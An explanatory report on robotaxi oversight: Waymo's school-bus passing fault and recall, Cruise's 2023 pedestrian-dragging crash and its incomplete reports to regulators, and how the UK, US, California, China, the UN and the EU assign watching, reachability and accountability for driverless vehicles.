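| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
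| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the correction worked |

Waymo finished updating its cars 56 days after the first known incident. It spent most of that time recognising the pattern, and the update was complete 18 days after it decided on the correction. The company linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. Its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.3 million miles. At that rate, a test operator who covers 25,000 miles a year would see one about every 50 years. Finding a fault this rare requires collecting incidents from the whole fleet.

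People outside the company also helped to find the problem. NHTSA acted on a media report of a Waymo car in Atlanta that had driven around a stopped school bus near children getting off. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet covering so many miles had probably done the same before. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded violations independently of Waymo, and the school district had documented 19 by 24 November. NHTSA's head of defect investigations then asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

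#### Checking the correction

The mileage formula also gives a rough test of the repair. At one citation per 1.3 million miles, the fleet had to drive about 4 million miles without another citation to show that the rate had fallen. That should have taken two weeks, or somewhat longer given school holidays and cities whose buses have no cameras.

Austin's lawyer counted five more violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the software updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, but the district recorded another violation after Waymo told it on 17 November that the problem was fixed (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). By late January 2026 the district's total was 23 (Education Week, 2026).

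One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent its remote staff a question about whether the bus had active signals, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update corrected a mistake in the software's priorities, so it could not have prevented this. Counting violations after a repair is useful because the count includes violations from every cause, even those the engineers have not thought of.

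NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo completed the update, and it wants to know why (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). It has not yet concluded that the repair was inadequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*). If that is right, later changes may have worked where the first update did not.

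### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The school-bus fault became known partly because other people had cameras. When a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, regulators depended much more on the company's own recordings. Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

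At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour. A Cruise car with nobody inside was travelling in the next lane. The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds and then threw her into the Cruise car's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman only if it had started braking by the moment she landed. It began braking 0.25 seconds before impact, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take more than a second to respond even to an expected hazard. But the software might have done better if it had slowed the car earlier. It had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not plan for what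 might happen after one.

The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour and dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise had designed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one. After a side collision that the software rated as less severe, they were to pull over to the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Just before the impact, the car's laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not classify this as a place to stop. The car finally stopped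 because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. No person could have braked in time for the first impact, but the second movement, which caused the more avoidable part of the harm, lasted about seven seconds, so someone in the driver's seat could have cut it short.

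### What Cruise told the regulators

A Cruise engineer told colleagues about the car's second movement at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met officials that day. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision, and their public statements described the Nissan but not the dragging.

Cruise had a 45-second video of the whole incident, including the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, staff played it, or tried to, in meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise staff did not mention the dragging in those meetings, because the company had decided to let the "video speak for itself". That afternoon the city's transport, police and fire departments saw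 the video without interruption and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

NHTSA received a copy within hours, but Cruise's written crash report to the agency left out the dragging. The DMV said it learned of the second movement from another government agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service with immediate effect and no end date, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Earlier that year, after an incident between a Cruise car and a fire engine, the DMV had taken the milder step of asking the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs.

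Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff intended to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Its findings call for some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, did not interview the regulators, and could not establish which video the DMV saw. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that the firm's report also did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

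Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian* (2024)). California's utilities commission settled with Cruise for $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

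#### Why speed made honest reporting more important

After an ordinary crash, police can ask the driver why the car moved. This car had no driver, and its first stop was too short for a bystander to tell whether it was still coming to rest or had stopped and set off again. The explanation was in the car's data, which Cruise held. When a machine makes several decisions within a second or two, investigators depend on its recordings and on the honesty of whoever supplies them.

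Other Cruise cars had the same faulty software, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to correct it. In the three weeks between the first meetings and the suspension, another car could have pulled over with somebody underneath. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, officials could have asked it to disable the pull-over manoeuvre while engineers worked on a repair.

California requires an automated vehicle to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. In the Cruise case, the most important events came after the collision. Cruise's car recorded them, but a system that stored only the legal minimum might not have.

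### Who must watch, be reachable or be answerable

Laws on driverless vehicles differ on whether a person must watch the vehicle, whether someone must be available to help, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

| Rules | Must somebody watch? | Must somebody be reachable? | Who is answerable? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | No | Depends on the system's design | Manufacturer | Approved in June, but not yet in force |
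| Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* | No | A user-in-charge, or a licensed operator if there is none | The authorised company and any licensed operator | Full authorisation scheme not yet open |
| US federal rules | No | No general requirement | Manufacturer | Crash reporting and recalls in use |
| California | Only when testing with a driver | Yes, over a two-way link | Permit holder | In use, with new police powers since July |
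| China's national guidelines for robotaxis | Remote safety staff, for at most three cars each | Yes | Operating company | Issued in 2023; new licences suspended in 2026 |

Governments have until 30 January 2027 to object to the UN regulation.

Britain's Act holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company can also commit a criminal offence under the Act if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information, the kind of conduct seen at Cruise. The government aims to open the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

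In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve an automated driving system before it goes into service. The federal government relies instead on oversight after deployment. Since 2021 companies have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA, and one such report prompted the agency's investigation of the Santa Monica collision (NHTSA). In June 2025 the agency extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

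California requires permits from the DMV, which issues separate ones for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. The utilities commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue the company a notice of non-compliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

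China's guidelines come closest to requiring live monitoring. They let fully automated taxis run without staff on board in approved areas if there is at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February 2026, when the company had about 70.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes overriding or stopping them. It does not require somebody to watch all the time. Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 14, so that article does not oblige carmakers to provide a human overseer. The European Commission must instead take the Act's human-oversight requirements into account when it writes new rules under those approval laws.

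### How strict the duties should be

Companies argue that heavy restrictions can lead to more deaths. If a robotaxi injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, keeping it off the road sends its passengers back to more dangerous cars. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo made a similar argument when it refused to suspend service at school times, saying that its November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 school bus violations a year, nearly all of them by human drivers, but people also drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo does, so these totals can't show who is safer.

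Companies also have reason to complain about uneven reporting, because they must report minor crashes that a human driver would not, and every report can become a news story. A longer deadline may also improve the reports. Cruise had the full video well before the fifth day after its collision, so under a five-day deadline it could not have blamed an omission on missing information. But a vehicle with a serious fault can then stay on the road for four more days before the regulator hears of it.

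Critics want companies to prove more before they expand. San Francisco had asked the utilities commission to make automated vehicles meet safety requirements before authorising their expansion in the city, and it repeated its objections when the DMV suspended Cruise (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023)). Approval in stages would expose fewer people to a fault that appears only after millions of miles. But the fleet would take longer to drive those miles, and a new release could still introduce a fault after the last stage, as the August 2025 update did.

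The critics' case is stronger on temporary limits. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a fault that justifies a restriction until somebody has shown that the repair works. Keeping Waymo's cars off Austin's streets for two hours on each of 180 school days would have taken them out of service for about 4 per cent of the year, including some busy hours. The school district could ask for this but not order it. When Waymo's cars later drove into closed motorway lanes, the company accepted a broader restriction while it worked on a repair.
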